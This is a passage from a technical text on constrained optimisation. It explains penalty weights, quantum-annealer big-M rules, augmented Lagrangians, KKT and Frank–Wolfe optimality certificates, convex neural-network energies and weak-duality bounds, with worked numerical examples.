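In the packing problem, the smallest possible excess is 1, so a large enough λ always makes it too expensive. A continuous quantity can break a rule by any amount, however small. Take the energy (x − 2)² with the constraint x ≤ 1. The best feasible answer is x = 1, with energy 1. With a quadratic penalty, the energy for x above 1 becomes

(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1)².

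Its slope, 2(x − 2) + 2λ(x − 1), is zero at

x = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ) = 1 + 1/(1 + λ).

The lowest point therefore exceeds the limit by 1/(1 + λ). The violation is 0.1 for λ = 9 and 0.01 for λ = 99. λ must be about a million to reduce the violation to 10⁻⁶, Gurobi's default tolerance, and no finite λ reduces it to zero.

Moving from x = 1 to x = 1 + ε lowers the original energy by about 2ε and adds a penalty of λε². However large λ is, λε² is smaller than 2ε when ε is small enough, so a slight violation always lowers the total energy. A linear penalty adds λε instead. For λ below 2, the lowest point is x = 2 − λ/2, which exceeds the limit by 1 − λ/2. When λ is 2 or more, the lowest point is x = 1.

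The threshold of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best energy falls as the limit loosens. If the limit rises from 1 to 1.01, the best energy falls from 1 to 0.9801, or about 2 units of energy per unit of x. (Multipliers can also provide lower bounds on the energy.)

### When a linear penalty is exact

A penalty is exact if some finite weight makes the constrained solution a minimum of the penalised energy. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) defines a threshold for a given solution, called the least exact penalty parameter. The solution is a local minimum of the penalised energy at every weight above this threshold, but not at any weight below it.

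Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, state a theorem that gives a sufficient weight. The problem is to minimise f(x) subject to equations g_i(x) = 0 and inequalities h_j(x) ≤ 0. The penalised energy is

f(x) + ρ Σ_i |g_i(x)| + ρ Σ_j max{0, h_j(x)},

and the weight ρ must be larger than the absolute value of every multiplier at the solution. The theorem has a strong version for convex problems and a weaker one for the rest.

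- **Convex problems.** The functions f and h_j are convex, and each g_i is a linear function plus a constant. Slater's condition also has to hold, meaning that some point satisfies all the equations and keeps every h_j strictly below zero. Then a point minimises the penalised energy if and only if it solves the constrained problem.
- **Other smooth problems.** The functions are twice differentiable, and multipliers exist at a local solution y. The function f plus the constraints, each times its multiplier, must curve upwards at y in every direction that the constraints allow to first order. Then y is a local minimum of the penalised energy.

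The second version allows other local minima, which may be infeasible. Suppose the only requirement is y³ − 3y + 3 = 0, which has one real solution, near −2.10. The penalty ρ|y³ − 3y + 3| also has a local minimum at y = 1, where the residual is 1. A descent from y = 2 with small steps ends there, and raising ρ does not change where it ends.

The lowest energy can also break a rule when Slater's condition fails. Suppose the task is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, and no value of x makes x² negative, so the condition fails. The penalised energy x + ρx² has its lowest point at x = −1/(2ρ), which is infeasible for every ρ. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) describes the general case. If a linear penalty is not exact, then as its weight grows, the minimisers approach a best feasible answer at which a condition of this type fails. The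 result assumes that the penalised energy grows without limit far from the origin.

Even an exact penalty doesn't guarantee that a search ends exactly on the limit. In the example with x ≤ 1 and λ = 3, the slope of the penalized energy is −2 just below the limit and +1 just above it. Gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps jumping across x = 1, so its last candidate may be slightly above the limit.

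### The cost of a large penalty weight

The multipliers depend on the unknown solution, so they can't be used to set the weight in advance. Choosing an enormous weight to be safe makes the search harder. With the quadratic penalty on x ≤ 1, gradient descent is stable above the limit only if the step size is below 1/(1 + λ). At half that step size, a search that starts at x = 0 reaches the limit in 7 steps for λ = 9 and in about 690,000 steps for λ = 999,999. This problem is called ill-conditioning. The energy curves so sharply above the limit that a step small enough to be stable there is far too small below it.

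A large weight can also prevent a search from passing through infeasible candidates to reach a better selection. The search that never exceeded the capacity got stuck at B and C, with energy −13. With a linear penalty and λ = 1.8, it can add A, which lowers the energy to −23 + 7.2 = −15.8, and then drop B, which lowers it to −16 and gives the best selection. With λ = 10, adding A would raise the energy from −13 to 17, so the search is stuck again.

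Kužel and colleagues describe this barrier for problems that require exactly k items. If the search changes one item at a time, it can only swap two items by passing through a selection with k − 1 or k + 1 items, where a quadratic penalty adds λ to the energy. In simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer energy-raising moves as its temperature falls, the chance of taking that step shrinks exponentially with λ at any fixed temperature.

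Some hardware has a further problem with precision. A quantum annealer, which searches for low-energy states of a physical system, represents the coefficients of the energy as physical strengths with a limited range. To fit a large penalty into that range, the operator has to scale down everything else. Kužel and colleagues work this out for the task of choosing half the points of a network so that as few lines as possible join them. On an idealised device with a maximum strength of J, the difference between a joined and an unjoined pair shrinks to

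J/(2λ + 1).

If J is 1 and the device can't distinguish strengths less than 0.01 apart, it can't distinguish connected pairs of points from unconnected ones once λ exceeds 49.5. The device can still favor selections with the right number of points, but it has no information about which points to select.

Many annealers also need several physical qubits for each variable, and another penalty keeps those qubits in agreement. If that penalty is too weak, the qubits can disagree and the device samples a different problem. Strengthening it scales down the original energy further. An output may therefore fail because of a penalty that wasn't in the modeller's energy function.

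### Safe weights for annealers

Annealers usually accept only quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO) problems, in which the variables are 0 or 1 and the energy contains only single variables and products of two. The packing capacity fits this format if extra variables record the unused capacity, so that weight plus unused capacity must equal 8. Every constraint has to become a penalty, and researchers call choosing its weight the big-M problem. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) describes a "Goldilocks region" of workable values and suggests starting at 75% to 150% of an estimate of the original energy's size. For the packing problem, that would be 12 to 24, which is safe, but the same rule may not give a safe weight for other problems.

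Other rules for choosing λ come with a proof. *Quantum Optimization in Loc(Q)ation Science* (2026) shows that, for whole-number problems with a linear energy, every lowest-energy answer is feasible and optimal if λ exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the cost coefficients. In the packing problem, that sum is 10 + 7 + 6 = 23, so the rule requires λ above 23, although any λ above 1 would work.

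Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating the quantum Big-M problem*, give a rule that often produces a smaller weight:

λ = E(known feasible answer) − L + δ,

where L is a lower bound on the original energy when the constraints are ignored, and δ is any positive number. The proof is short. If the constraints involve only whole numbers, the squared residual of an infeasible answer is at least 1, so its penalised energy is at least L + λ. By the choice of λ, this equals the energy of the known feasible answer plus δ, so no infeasible answer can have the lowest energy. In the packing problem, L is −23. If B and C is the known feasible answer, any λ above 10 is safe, and if it is A and C, any λ above 7 is.

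For random sparse problems and set partitioning, the weights that Alessandroni and colleagues calculated were about a tenth of those obtained by adding up the coefficients. They also measured the gap between the two lowest energies as a share of the energy range, because a small gap makes the best answer harder to single out. In the packing problem with a quadratic penalty, this share is 3/73 (about 4%) when λ = 5 and 3/377 (about 0.8%) when λ = 24. In their tests, the smaller weights made this share 10 to 100 times larger, and 1,000 times larger for some investment portfolio problems.

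They then ran ten small portfolio problems, each with six variables, on a quantum computer made by IonQ. The smaller weights made the best answer more than ten times as likely to appear. In one problem, its probability rose above 0.3, while the larger weight gave results close to random guessing. Each problem has only 64 candidates, so the experiment shows the effect of the weight but not how useful the hardware is for large problems.

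All these guarantees concern the lowest-energy answer, but an approximate solver may return another one. Suppose a sampler returns each packing selection with probability proportional to exp(−E), and the quadratic penalty has λ = 1.1. The lowest-energy selection, A and C, obeys the weight limit and has energy −16. But A and B, which is overweight, has energy −15.9, so the sampler returns it about 46% of the time. Raising λ to 5 reduces this to 1.7%.

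The same group later addressed this problem. Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*, look for a weight with which the solver returns a feasible answer, if required one below a chosen energy, with at least a chosen probability. They prove that finding the smallest such weight is NP-hard even approximately, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm settles for a weight that is large enough:

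1. It draws random feasible answers to estimate how their energies are distributed.
2. It calculates how many candidates have each possible squared residual.
3. It uses both results to bound the probability of an unsuitable output, and solves for the weight that brings this bound down to the target.

The guarantee holds for a sampler that follows exp(−E/T) exactly at a known temperature T. Real solvers only approximate this, so the group also tested the weights in practice. On Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a special-purpose conventional computer, the share of feasible outputs rose from zero to nearly 100% as the weight increased over a fairly narrow range. Above that range, the average energy of the feasible outputs rose. A simple, safe formula based on the sum of the coefficients gave weights of around 10⁸ to 10¹⁰, several orders of magnitude too high.

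With the calculated weights, the Digital Annealer exceeded targets of 25%, 50% and 75% in all the tests, including those on problems with up to 4,096 variables. Simulated annealing fell slightly short at high temperatures on two of the three problem types. The group also ran tests on a Quantinuum quantum computer, with a target of 50% for portfolios that were feasible and not among the worst quarter. For problems with 15 variables and a circuit of depth 2, the calculated weight reached about 92% and the simple formula reached 69%. At depth 1, the simple formula missed the target, reaching 48%.

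A target of 75% still allows a quarter of the outputs to be unsuitable. The calculation helps the user run the solver efficiently, but each output needs its own feasibility check.

### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian method avoids very large weights by combining a moderate quadratic penalty with a linear term that it adjusts between searches. In the example with the limit x ≤ 1, the energy becomes

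(x − 2)² + μ(x − 1) + λ(x − 1)².

After each search, the method adds 2λ(x − 1) to μ and searches again. This update treats the constraint as x = 1, which is enough here because every search ends above the limit. For a general inequality, the method also keeps μ nonnegative and adjusts the formula for candidates well inside the limit.

With λ = 9 and μ = 0, the first search ends at x = 1.1, so μ rises to 1.8. The second ends at x = 1.01, and μ rises to 1.98. Each round divides the violation by 1 + λ = 10, reducing it to 10⁻⁶ after six rounds, while μ approaches the multiplier of 2. The quadratic penalty alone would need a weight of about a million to get that close. The violation still never reaches zero, so the checker has to apply a tolerance or repair the output.

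A linear term can also reduce the weight that a yes-or-no problem needs. Suppose five points lie in a row, with lines joining neighbours, and the task is to choose exactly four points with as few joined pairs as possible. The best choices have two joined pairs, so their energy is 2. With a quadratic penalty alone, choosing only the first, third and fifth points gives energy λ, so λ must exceed 2. Now add the term −2 × (number chosen − 4), which adds 2 to the energy for each missing point and subtracts 2 for each extra one. The best choice of three points and the choice of all five then both have energy 2 + λ, while the best choices of four still have energy 2, so any positive λ is enough.

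Kužel and colleagues prove that for some problems a linear term alone can enforce the required number. Finding the smallest sufficient quadratic weight is NP-hard in general, so they start from an estimate and correct it with the augmented Lagrangian method. Across a wide range of conventional and quantum solvers, they found that the penalty strategy mattered almost as much as solver quality and that iterative strategies appeared the most efficient.

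In Kužel and colleagues' adaptation, unlike in the continuous example, the search may alternate between one point too few and one too many while the corrections to μ grow. They stop this by fixing μ at a weighted average of its last two corrected values. The next search then typically returns the right number of points, though this isn't guaranteed. Counting the points is an easy way to check.

### A composite energy in practice

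An energy often contains several terms besides the constraint, and each can pull the output towards a violation. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Settling*, uses a composite energy of this kind:

E_total(s) = E_constraint(s) + λ_p ‖s − p‖² + λ_s R(s).

Here s is the candidate and p is an initial proposal. The second term, the anchor, keeps the answer close to the proposal, and R(s) penalises roughness. The search starts near p and follows the gradient downhill. It can enforce only simple bounds on the variables as hard limits, so it relies on the first term to keep the answer valid.

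In the main experiment, s is a route of 40 waypoints from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), past two circular obstacles of radius 0.25. The proposal is the average of two valid routes that pass the obstacles on opposite sides, so it runs straight through both. The constraint term has a weight of 80 and the anchor a weight of 0.05. A route succeeds if every waypoint clears both obstacles by at least 0.02.

A simplified calculation shows how the anchor shifts the lowest point. Suppose a waypoint directly above an obstacle should be at least 0.27 from its centre, and the proposal runs through the centre. If the constraint term is a quadratic penalty, the energy at distance h, for h up to 0.27, is

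80(0.27 − h)² + 0.05h².

The energy is lowest at h = 0.26983, about 0.00017 closer than the rule allows, even though the constraint has 1,600 times the weight of the anchor. A modeller can compensate by penalising distances below a larger value, such as 0.30, while the checker still requires 0.27.

Saad Saoud tested the method on 100 random arrangements of the obstacles, and 99 routes succeeded. The other route missed the obstacle but broke the stated rule, with a clearance of 0.01674 instead of 0.02. That shortfall of 0.00326 is nearly twenty times the shortfall in the simplified calculation, so the anchor is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The smoothness term may have contributed, and the starting point also matters. The method randomly disturbs the proposal once at the start. All 100 routes succeeded with smaller disturbances, but only 94 did with larger ones.

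A rival method in the same experiment, which started from random noise and added progressively smaller amounts of it, succeeded in all 100 cases. Its routes were much rougher, with an average roughness of 0.02631 compared with 0.00092. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the single failure to the preference for smooth routes. Saad Saoud presents the experiment as a controlled test of the mechanism, with a hand-written energy, and makes no claim about learned energies in realistic settings.

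The experiment detected the failure because it measured each waypoint's distance to the obstacles separately from the energy. Elsewhere in the paper, Saad Saoud defines valid answers as those whose energy is at or below a threshold. If that energy were the composite one, a very smooth route close to the proposal could count as valid even if it came slightly too close to an obstacle.

### Rules meant to be soft

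A moderate penalty is the right tool for rules that are preferences the modeller is willing to trade off. Suppose the bag can hold more than 8, but the hiker would rather not carry the extra weight. With a quadratic penalty and λ = 0.5, A and B is now the correct answer. An auditor can report that this selection is 1 unit over the preferred weight, which adds 0.5 to the energy, and that its value is 1 higher than that of A and C. The auditor can't report that the preference was satisfied, because the residual is 1.

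The audit can also show how much the answer depends on the penalty coefficient λ. The pair A and B has the lowest energy for any λ between 0.4 and 1. Below 0.4, the best choice is all three items, and above 1, it is A and C. That range may reassure a hiker who isn't sure about setting λ to 0.5. For larger problems, finding the range takes more searches and proofs that no better answer exists at each λ.

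When an energy has several soft rules, the audit needs to list each one separately, with the residual in its own units, the penalty weight and the resulting penalty. The penalty alone isn't enough, particularly if a learned energy sets the scale. In the earlier example from Manchingal and colleagues' travel planner, overspending by $700 adds a penalty of 0.56. The planner will accept that overspend whenever the learned quality score improves by more than 0.56 and nothing else changes. Travellers can judge an overspend of $700, but few could say whether such a gain in the quality score justifies it.

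## Testing for a stationary point, and when that settles the matter

Without constraints, the gradient of a smooth energy is zero at its lowest point, so a checker can test an output by computing the gradient at that output. With constraints, the gradient at the lowest allowed point may not be zero. In the earlier example of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the best answer is x = 1, but the slope there is −2. The energy would fall if x rose above 1, but the constraint forbids that. A stationary point is a point where no small allowed change lowers the energy to first order, so x = 1 is stationary even though the slope there is not zero.

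### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

The standard test for a stationary point is the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) test. Suppose the task is to minimise f(x) subject to equations g_i(x) = 0 and inequalities h_j(x) ≤ 0. Each equation has a multiplier ν_i and each inequality has a multiplier μ_j. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the test's four conditions, and a checker can measure how far an output and its multipliers are from satisfying each one.

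| Condition | In symbols | What the checker measures |
|---|---|---|
| The output is feasible | g_i(x) = 0 and h_j(x) ≤ 0 | The residual of each constraint |
| Inequalities have no negative multipliers | μ_j ≥ 0 | The most negative μ_j |
| Only inequalities at their limit have nonzero multipliers | μ_j h_j(x) = 0 | The largest product, ignoring its sign |
| The slopes cancel | ∇f(x) + Σ_i ν_i ∇g_i(x) + Σ_j μ_j ∇h_j(x) = 0 | The length of the left-hand side |

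A ball that has rolled down a slope and come to rest against a wall behaves the same way. The wall's push cancels the slope's pull, but the wall can push in only one direction, and only while the ball touches it.

In the example, h(x) = x − 1 and the last condition is 2(x − 2) + μ = 0.

| x | μ | Residual of x ≤ 1 | μ(x − 1) | 2(x − 2) + μ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
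| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | Fails |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fails |

None of these rows has a negative multiplier. But if the limit were x ≤ 3, cancelling the slope at x = 3 would require μ = −2, and a negative multiplier would mean that moving away from the limit lowers the energy.

The multipliers are a certificate, so the check doesn't depend on where they came from. In the second row, the output is the best answer and only its certificate is wrong. An augmented Lagrangian search produces multipliers as a by-product. After two rounds, the earlier run had reached x = 1.01 with μ = 1.98, where the slopes cancel exactly and the residual is 0.01. If a search supplies no multipliers, the checker can set them to zero for every inequality that is not at its limit, then find the rest by solving the last condition, which is a system of linear equations.

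A best answer can also fail the test with every multiplier. The TTIC lecture notes *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026) show this for the earlier problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. At x = 0, the slope of the energy is 1 and the slope of the constraint is 0, so no multiplier can make them cancel. If a convex problem meets Slater's condition, every best answer has multipliers that pass the test. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that the condition requires a feasible point where the nonlinear inequalities hold strictly, but the linear ones need not.

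### Why convexity makes the test conclusive

Suppose f and every h_j are convex, and every g_i is linear apart from a constant. If x passes the test, then for any other feasible point z,

f(z) ≥ f(z) + Σ_i ν_i g_i(z) + Σ_j μ_j h_j(z) ≥ f(x) + Σ_i ν_i g_i(x) + Σ_j μ_j h_j(x) = f(x).

The first step holds because z is feasible, so the added terms are zero or negative. The second holds because the sum in the middle is convex and its gradient is zero at x, so x minimizes it. The third step follows from the first and third conditions in the table. Therefore, no feasible point has a lower energy than x.

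The same argument still gives a bound when only the third condition fails. For x = 0.5 and μ = 3, the chain ends in f(x) − 1.5 instead of f(x), so the output's energy is at most 1.5 above the lowest feasible energy. The actual excess is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25.

Without convexity, the second step fails, because a zero gradient no longer identifies the lowest point. The bottom of the wrong valley in the double-well energy passes the test, and so does the top of the ridge. Constraints can add more false passes. If the task is to minimise −x² with x between −1 and 2, three points pass: x = −1 with energy −1, x = 0 with energy 0, and x = 2 with energy −4. Only x = 2 is the minimum, and x = 0 has the highest energy in the allowed range.

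### Even a local minimum can be hard to confirm

For a non-convex energy, an auditor might settle for the weaker claim that no nearby feasible point has a lower energy. This is sometimes easy to confirm. In the double-well example, the gradient at y = −0.947 is zero and the second derivative is about 7, so the point is a local minimum. But *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming* (Murty and Kabadi, 1987) proves that deciding whether a feasible point fails to be a local minimum is NP-complete, even for quadratic energies with simple constraints, so no known method can decide it efficiently in every case.

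An energy that Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) use in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* helps to explain why. Take a network, give each point i a number x_i ≥ 0, choose a constant k, and let

E(x) = k(Σ_i x_i² + 2 Σ_{joined pairs} x_i x_j) − (Σ_i x_i)².

The gradient is zero at the origin, where every x_i is zero, so the origin passes the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker test for every network. If s points have no lines between them, and each of their numbers is set to a small t while the rest stay at zero, the energy becomes s(k − s)t². When s is greater than k, this is negative however small t is, so the origin isn't a local minimum. Ahmadi and Zhang also show that if the network has no such set with more than k points, the energy is never negative and the origin is a minimum.

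In the ring of five points, at most two points can be chosen without a line between them. The origin is a minimum when k = 2.5 but not when k = 1.5, because two unjoined points then give an energy of −t². For a large network, testing whether the origin is a minimum amounts to deciding whether the network contains a large set of unjoined points, a well-known NP-hard problem.

If the origin isn't a local minimum, a direction in which the energy falls is a short proof of that, and a checker can confirm it with one calculation. But there is generally no short proof that the origin is a local minimum unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

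Moving to an easier point does not always solve the problem. Ahmadi and Zhang prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can find a local minimum for every quadratic energy over a bounded region with linear constraints. This settled a question open since at least 1992. Some classes of energy are easier. For example, *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) gives an efficient test for whether a point is a local minimum of a cubic polynomial without constraints.

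### A gap the checker can calculate

Searches usually stop near a stationary point instead of exactly on it. The residuals in the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker test then have no obvious meaning, because the residual of the last condition measures slope rather than energy. For a convex energy over a bounded convex set Y, the Frank–Wolfe gap avoids this problem:

G(y) = max_{v in Y} ∇E(y) · (y − v).

The Frank-Wolfe gap G(y) is the largest drop, from y to any point in Y, along the tangent to the energy at y. A convex energy never dips below its tangent, so no point in Y has an energy more than G(y) below that of y. The gap is zero exactly at the best answers, and Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, describes it as an easily computable certificate of optimality.

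Suppose the search for the lowest point of (x − 2)² between 0 and 1 stops at x = 0.9. The slope there is −2.2 and the tangent is lowest at x = 1, so the gap is 2.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. The value at 0.9 actually exceeds the minimum by 1.21 − 1 = 0.21. The auditor can calculate the gap without knowing where the lowest point is or how the search reached 0.9. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) points out that certificates of this kind work with any optimisation algorithm.

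As *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) explains, the gap is zero at any stationary point, but it limits how far the energy can be above its minimum only if the energy is convex. In the double-well example with y between −2 and 2, the gap at y = −0.947 is zero although the energy is 0.390 above the minimum.

Sharp corners in an energy also cause trouble. For E(y) = |y| with y between −1 and 1, the output y = 0.000001 is almost perfect, but the slope there is 1, so the gap is slightly more than 1. That is a correct upper limit but too loose to be useful. At y = 0, the graph has no single slope, so the checker may use the slope of any line that touches the graph there and stays on or below it elsewhere. A horizontal line qualifies and gives a gap of zero.

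### Networks that are convex by construction

Learned energies are usually far from convex. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, describe a type of network that is convex in the candidate y whatever data someone trains it on. Each layer calculates

z_{i+1} = σ(W_i z_i + V_i y + b_i),

where z_i is the output of the layer before, and the last layer gives the energy. Two restrictions are sufficient. No entry of W_i may be negative, and the function σ must be convex and never decrease, as with max(0, u). The entries of V_i, which multiply the candidate directly, can have either sign.

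The first layer has no earlier output to add, so it applies σ to a linear function of y, and the result is convex. For later layers, *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains that a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and that applying σ keeps it convex. A single negative weight can make the result non-convex. For example, max(0, 1 − max(0, y)) is 1 at y = −1 and 0 at y = 1. A convex function with those values could be at most 0.5 at the midpoint, y = 0, but this function is 1 there.

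Roketlishvili and colleagues use a variant of this network for each local rule of a puzzle. The variant, also due to Amos and colleagues, is convex in the candidate but can depend in any way on the description of the rule. They keep the restricted weights positive by passing them through the function log(1 + e^u). The energy of the whole puzzle is a sum of these networks' outputs with non-negative weights w_k, so it is convex too. A bigger puzzle adds more terms, but the sum still has no local minimum higher than its global minimum. An auditor can confirm this by inspecting the formula and the signs of the weights, without running the search.

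Training has two stages. The first teaches the network to give valid patterns, such as a row with one queen, lower energies than invalid ones, such as a row with too few or too many. The second runs the search on whole puzzles and adjusts the weights so that the search ends closer to known solutions.

For N-Queens, the search takes gradient steps on a relaxed board, moving the result after each step to the nearest board whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Roketlishvili and colleagues give the standard guarantee that, with a small enough fixed step size, the energy after T steps is within a constant divided by T of its lowest value. But their experiments run 50 steps of Adam, an adaptive method with changing step sizes that the guarantee doesn't cover. For a given final board, the Frank–Wolfe gap is the same whichever method produced it.

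The maximum in the gap is also easy to find for these problems. In graph colouring, each point of the graph has one number per colour, and the tangent is lowest if each point takes the colour with the smallest gradient entry. For N-Queens, the program has to pick one square in every row and column with the smallest sum of gradient entries, which standard algorithms do exactly. The networks for both tasks are smooth, but the one for 3-SAT uses max(0, u) and so has corners. Amos and colleagues warn that the gradient of such a network won't be zero at the solution.

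### A certified optimum that decodes to an invalid output

These certificates apply only to the relaxed answer. Suppose the bag in the packing problem has a capacity of 7 instead of 8. The relaxed answer with all of A and two thirds of C weighs exactly 7 and has energy −14. It passes the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker test with a multiplier of 2 for the capacity and 1 for the rule that the share of B can't be negative. The energy is linear and therefore convex, so no relaxed answer has lower energy. But rounding to the nearest whole number gives A and C, which weigh 8 and don't fit. The best feasible selection is B and C, with energy −13.

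Puzzles with several solutions pose a further difficulty, because if two solutions both have the lowest energy, convexity means that the point halfway between them also has the lowest energy. For example, four queens can be placed on a four-by-four board without conflict in only two ways, in columns 2, 4, 1, 3 or in columns 3, 1, 4, 2, reading from the top row down. The board halfway between these has two entries of 0.5 in every row. A decoder that breaks ties by taking the leftmost entry puts the queens in columns 2, 1, 1, 2, which is invalid.

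Roketlishvili and colleagues add a tiny random linear term to the energy to break such ties. The energy stays convex, but they state that the term doesn't guarantee a valid output. On four-by-four boards, single searches produced a valid output only 28% of the time. Running more searches helps because they can end at different low-energy boards that decode to different outputs.

They measure this risk by a decoding margin. Some relaxed answers decode to an invalid output, and others lie on the border of that set. The margin is the lowest energy among both groups minus the lowest energy of all relaxed answers. Any answer whose energy is above that overall minimum by less than the margin decodes to a valid output. If both four-queens solutions have the lowest energy, the margin is zero, because the board halfway between them lies on the border.

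### The transfer theorem

The main theorem of Roketlishvili and colleagues transfers a guarantee from an ideal energy to a learned one. It involves three numbers:

- γ is the decoding margin of a convex reference energy, which serves as the ideal.
- Δ is the largest difference between the learned energy and the reference energy at any relaxed answer.
- δ is the largest possible excess of the search result over the lowest learned energy.

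If 2Δ + δ < γ, the search result decodes to a valid output.

Suppose γ = 1, Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, so that 2Δ + δ = 0.8. Under the reference energy, every badly decoding answer is at least 1 above the lowest point. The learned energy may be up to 0.3 lower at such an answer and up to 0.3 higher at that lowest point, which leaves a gap of at least 0.4. The search result is at most 0.2 above the lowest learned energy, so it can't be one of these answers. With Δ = 0.45, the gap could be as small as 0.1. The result might still decode correctly, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

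In a sum of local energies, Δ is at most the weighted sum of the errors in the terms. An eight-by-eight board has 46 rows, columns and diagonals, counting single corner squares as diagonals. If each term has weight 1 and an error of up to 0.01, Δ can reach 0.46. With a margin of γ = 1, the search must then come within 0.08 of the lowest energy for the guarantee to hold. A ten-by-ten board has 58 lines, so Δ can reach 0.58. 2Δ then exceeds 1, and the guarantee is lost even for a perfect search unless the margin grows with the board.

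An auditor can put an upper limit on δ by calculating the Frank–Wolfe gap. Δ is much harder to bound from above, because it covers every relaxed answer. Comparing the two energies at a million boards shows only that Δ is at least the largest difference found. γ requires a suitable reference energy. Roketlishvili and colleagues observe that the squared distance to a valid solution would work, but constructing it requires knowing the solution. They also prove that a general recipe is unlikely to exist, because a procedure that could efficiently build a convex energy with a reasonably large margin for every solvable 3-SAT problem would provide an efficient way to solve them all.

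### Measuring the margin of the trained energy

The auditor can avoid both Δ and γ by computing the learned energy's margin directly. A decoder that picks one queen per row produces an invalid eight-queens board only if two queens share a column or a diagonal, which can happen on 504 pairs of squares. For each pair, the auditor minimizes the energy over the relaxed boards that would decode to queens on those two squares. Each of these problems is convex, so a tangent at any trial board gives a lower bound on the minimum. If the smallest of the 504 bounds is above the energy of some relaxed board, the difference is a proven lower bound on the margin. For a 3-SAT formula, there is one problem per clause.

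In graph colouring, a single gradient, calculated at a valid colouring z, may be enough to settle the question. Suppose the network has two points joined by a line, and z makes the first red and the second green. The gradient entries at the first point are 0.3 for red and 1.1 for green, and at the second they are 0.9 for red and 0.4 for green. The entry for the colour not chosen is higher by 0.8 at the first point and by 0.5 at the second. Roketlishvili and colleagues prove that if the smaller difference, here 0.5, is positive, z is the only relaxed answer with the lowest energy. Any relaxed answer with a Frank–Wolfe gap below half that difference, here 0.25, then decodes to z.

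This certificate can't exist if the energy is symmetric in the colours, because swapping red and green then gives another colouring with the same energy. When it does exist, it proves that the model has no lower-energy answer, but the auditor can check that z is valid without it.

### A decoding rule with numbers

Another rule of Roketlishvili and colleagues uses the shape of the energy around its lowest point. Let y* be the only relaxed answer with the lowest energy, and suppose it decodes to a valid output. In each row, subtract the second-largest entry from the largest, and let t be the smallest of these differences, the top-two gap. Suppose also that the energy rises at least as fast as a parabola with curvature κ:

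E(y) − E(y*) ≥ (κ/2) × (distance from y to y*)².

Then every relaxed answer with an excess energy below κt²/8 decodes to the same output as y*. For κ = 2 and t = 0.8, the limit is 2 × 0.64/8 = 0.16. An excess below 0.16 means that the squared distance from y* is also below 0.16, so no entry can change by as much as 0.4. If a row of y* is 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, the first entry stays above 0.5 and the others stay below 0.5, so the decoder still picks the first. The limit could be twice as large, because the difference between two entries can change by at most √2 times the distance. Any excess below 0.32 would therefore be safe too.

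The auditor has the output of the search, not y*, but can still estimate t if κ is known. Suppose κ = 2 and the Frank–Wolfe gap is 0.04. The output is then at most 0.2 from y*, and the difference between any two of its entries is within 0.29 of the same difference in y*. If the top-two gap is 0.8 in the output, it is at least 0.51 in y*, so both decode to the same board. The auditor can then test that board against the written rules.

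κ itself is difficult to establish, because the inequality has to hold for every relaxed answer. A network built from max(0, u) consists of flat pieces and may have no curvature at all, and Roketlishvili and colleagues acknowledge that convex energies can have flat regions. A developer can guarantee a value by adding κ/2 times the sum of the squared entries to the energy. But in a row that adds up to 1, that sum is smallest when all the entries are equal. The added term therefore pulls the lowest point towards undecided boards and tends to shrink the top-two gap on which the rule depends.

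## Proving how good an output is when the energy is not convex

The Frank–Wolfe gap works because a convex energy never falls below its tangent. When the energy isn't convex, or the answers must be whole numbers, an auditor needs another way to find a lower bound on the energy of every feasible answer. The output's energy minus this bound is the optimality gap, and no feasible answer can have an energy lower than the output's by more than this gap.

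### Weak duality

One way to get a lower bound is to drop a constraint and put a price on it instead. Suppose the task is to minimise E(y) over a set Y, subject to h(y) ≤ 0. Choose any price μ ≥ 0 and let

D(μ) = min_{y in Y} [E(y) + μ h(y)].

Weak duality is the fact that D(μ) is a lower bound, whatever the price. For every feasible y,

E(y) ≥ E(y) + μ h(y), because μ ≥ 0 and h(y) ≤ 0, and

E(y) + μ h(y) ≥ D(μ), because D(μ) is the minimum over all of Y.

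Both lines hold even if E is not convex and Y contains only whole-number answers. Unlike a penalty term, the Lagrange multiplier term also subtracts energy for unused capacity, so the total for a feasible answer can be lower than its real energy.

In the packing problem, h(y) is the total weight minus 8. Each item adds a penalty of 1.75 times its weight.

| Item | Value | Price of its weight | Value left over |
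|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 5.25 | 0.75 |

If we subtract 1.75 from a selection's value for each unit of its weight, at most 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 remains. A selection that fits weighs at most 8, so we subtract at most 8 × 1.75 = 14, and its value is at most 16. The energy is therefore at least −16, and A and C together reach this bound. The earlier argument that no item is worth more than twice its weight used 2 in place of 1.75, and any number from 1.75 to 2 gives the same bound.

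The same price gives a bound for a larger bag.

| Capacity | Bound on value | Rounded down | Best selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 16 | A and C, worth 16 |
| 9 | 17.75 | 17 | A and B, worth 17 |
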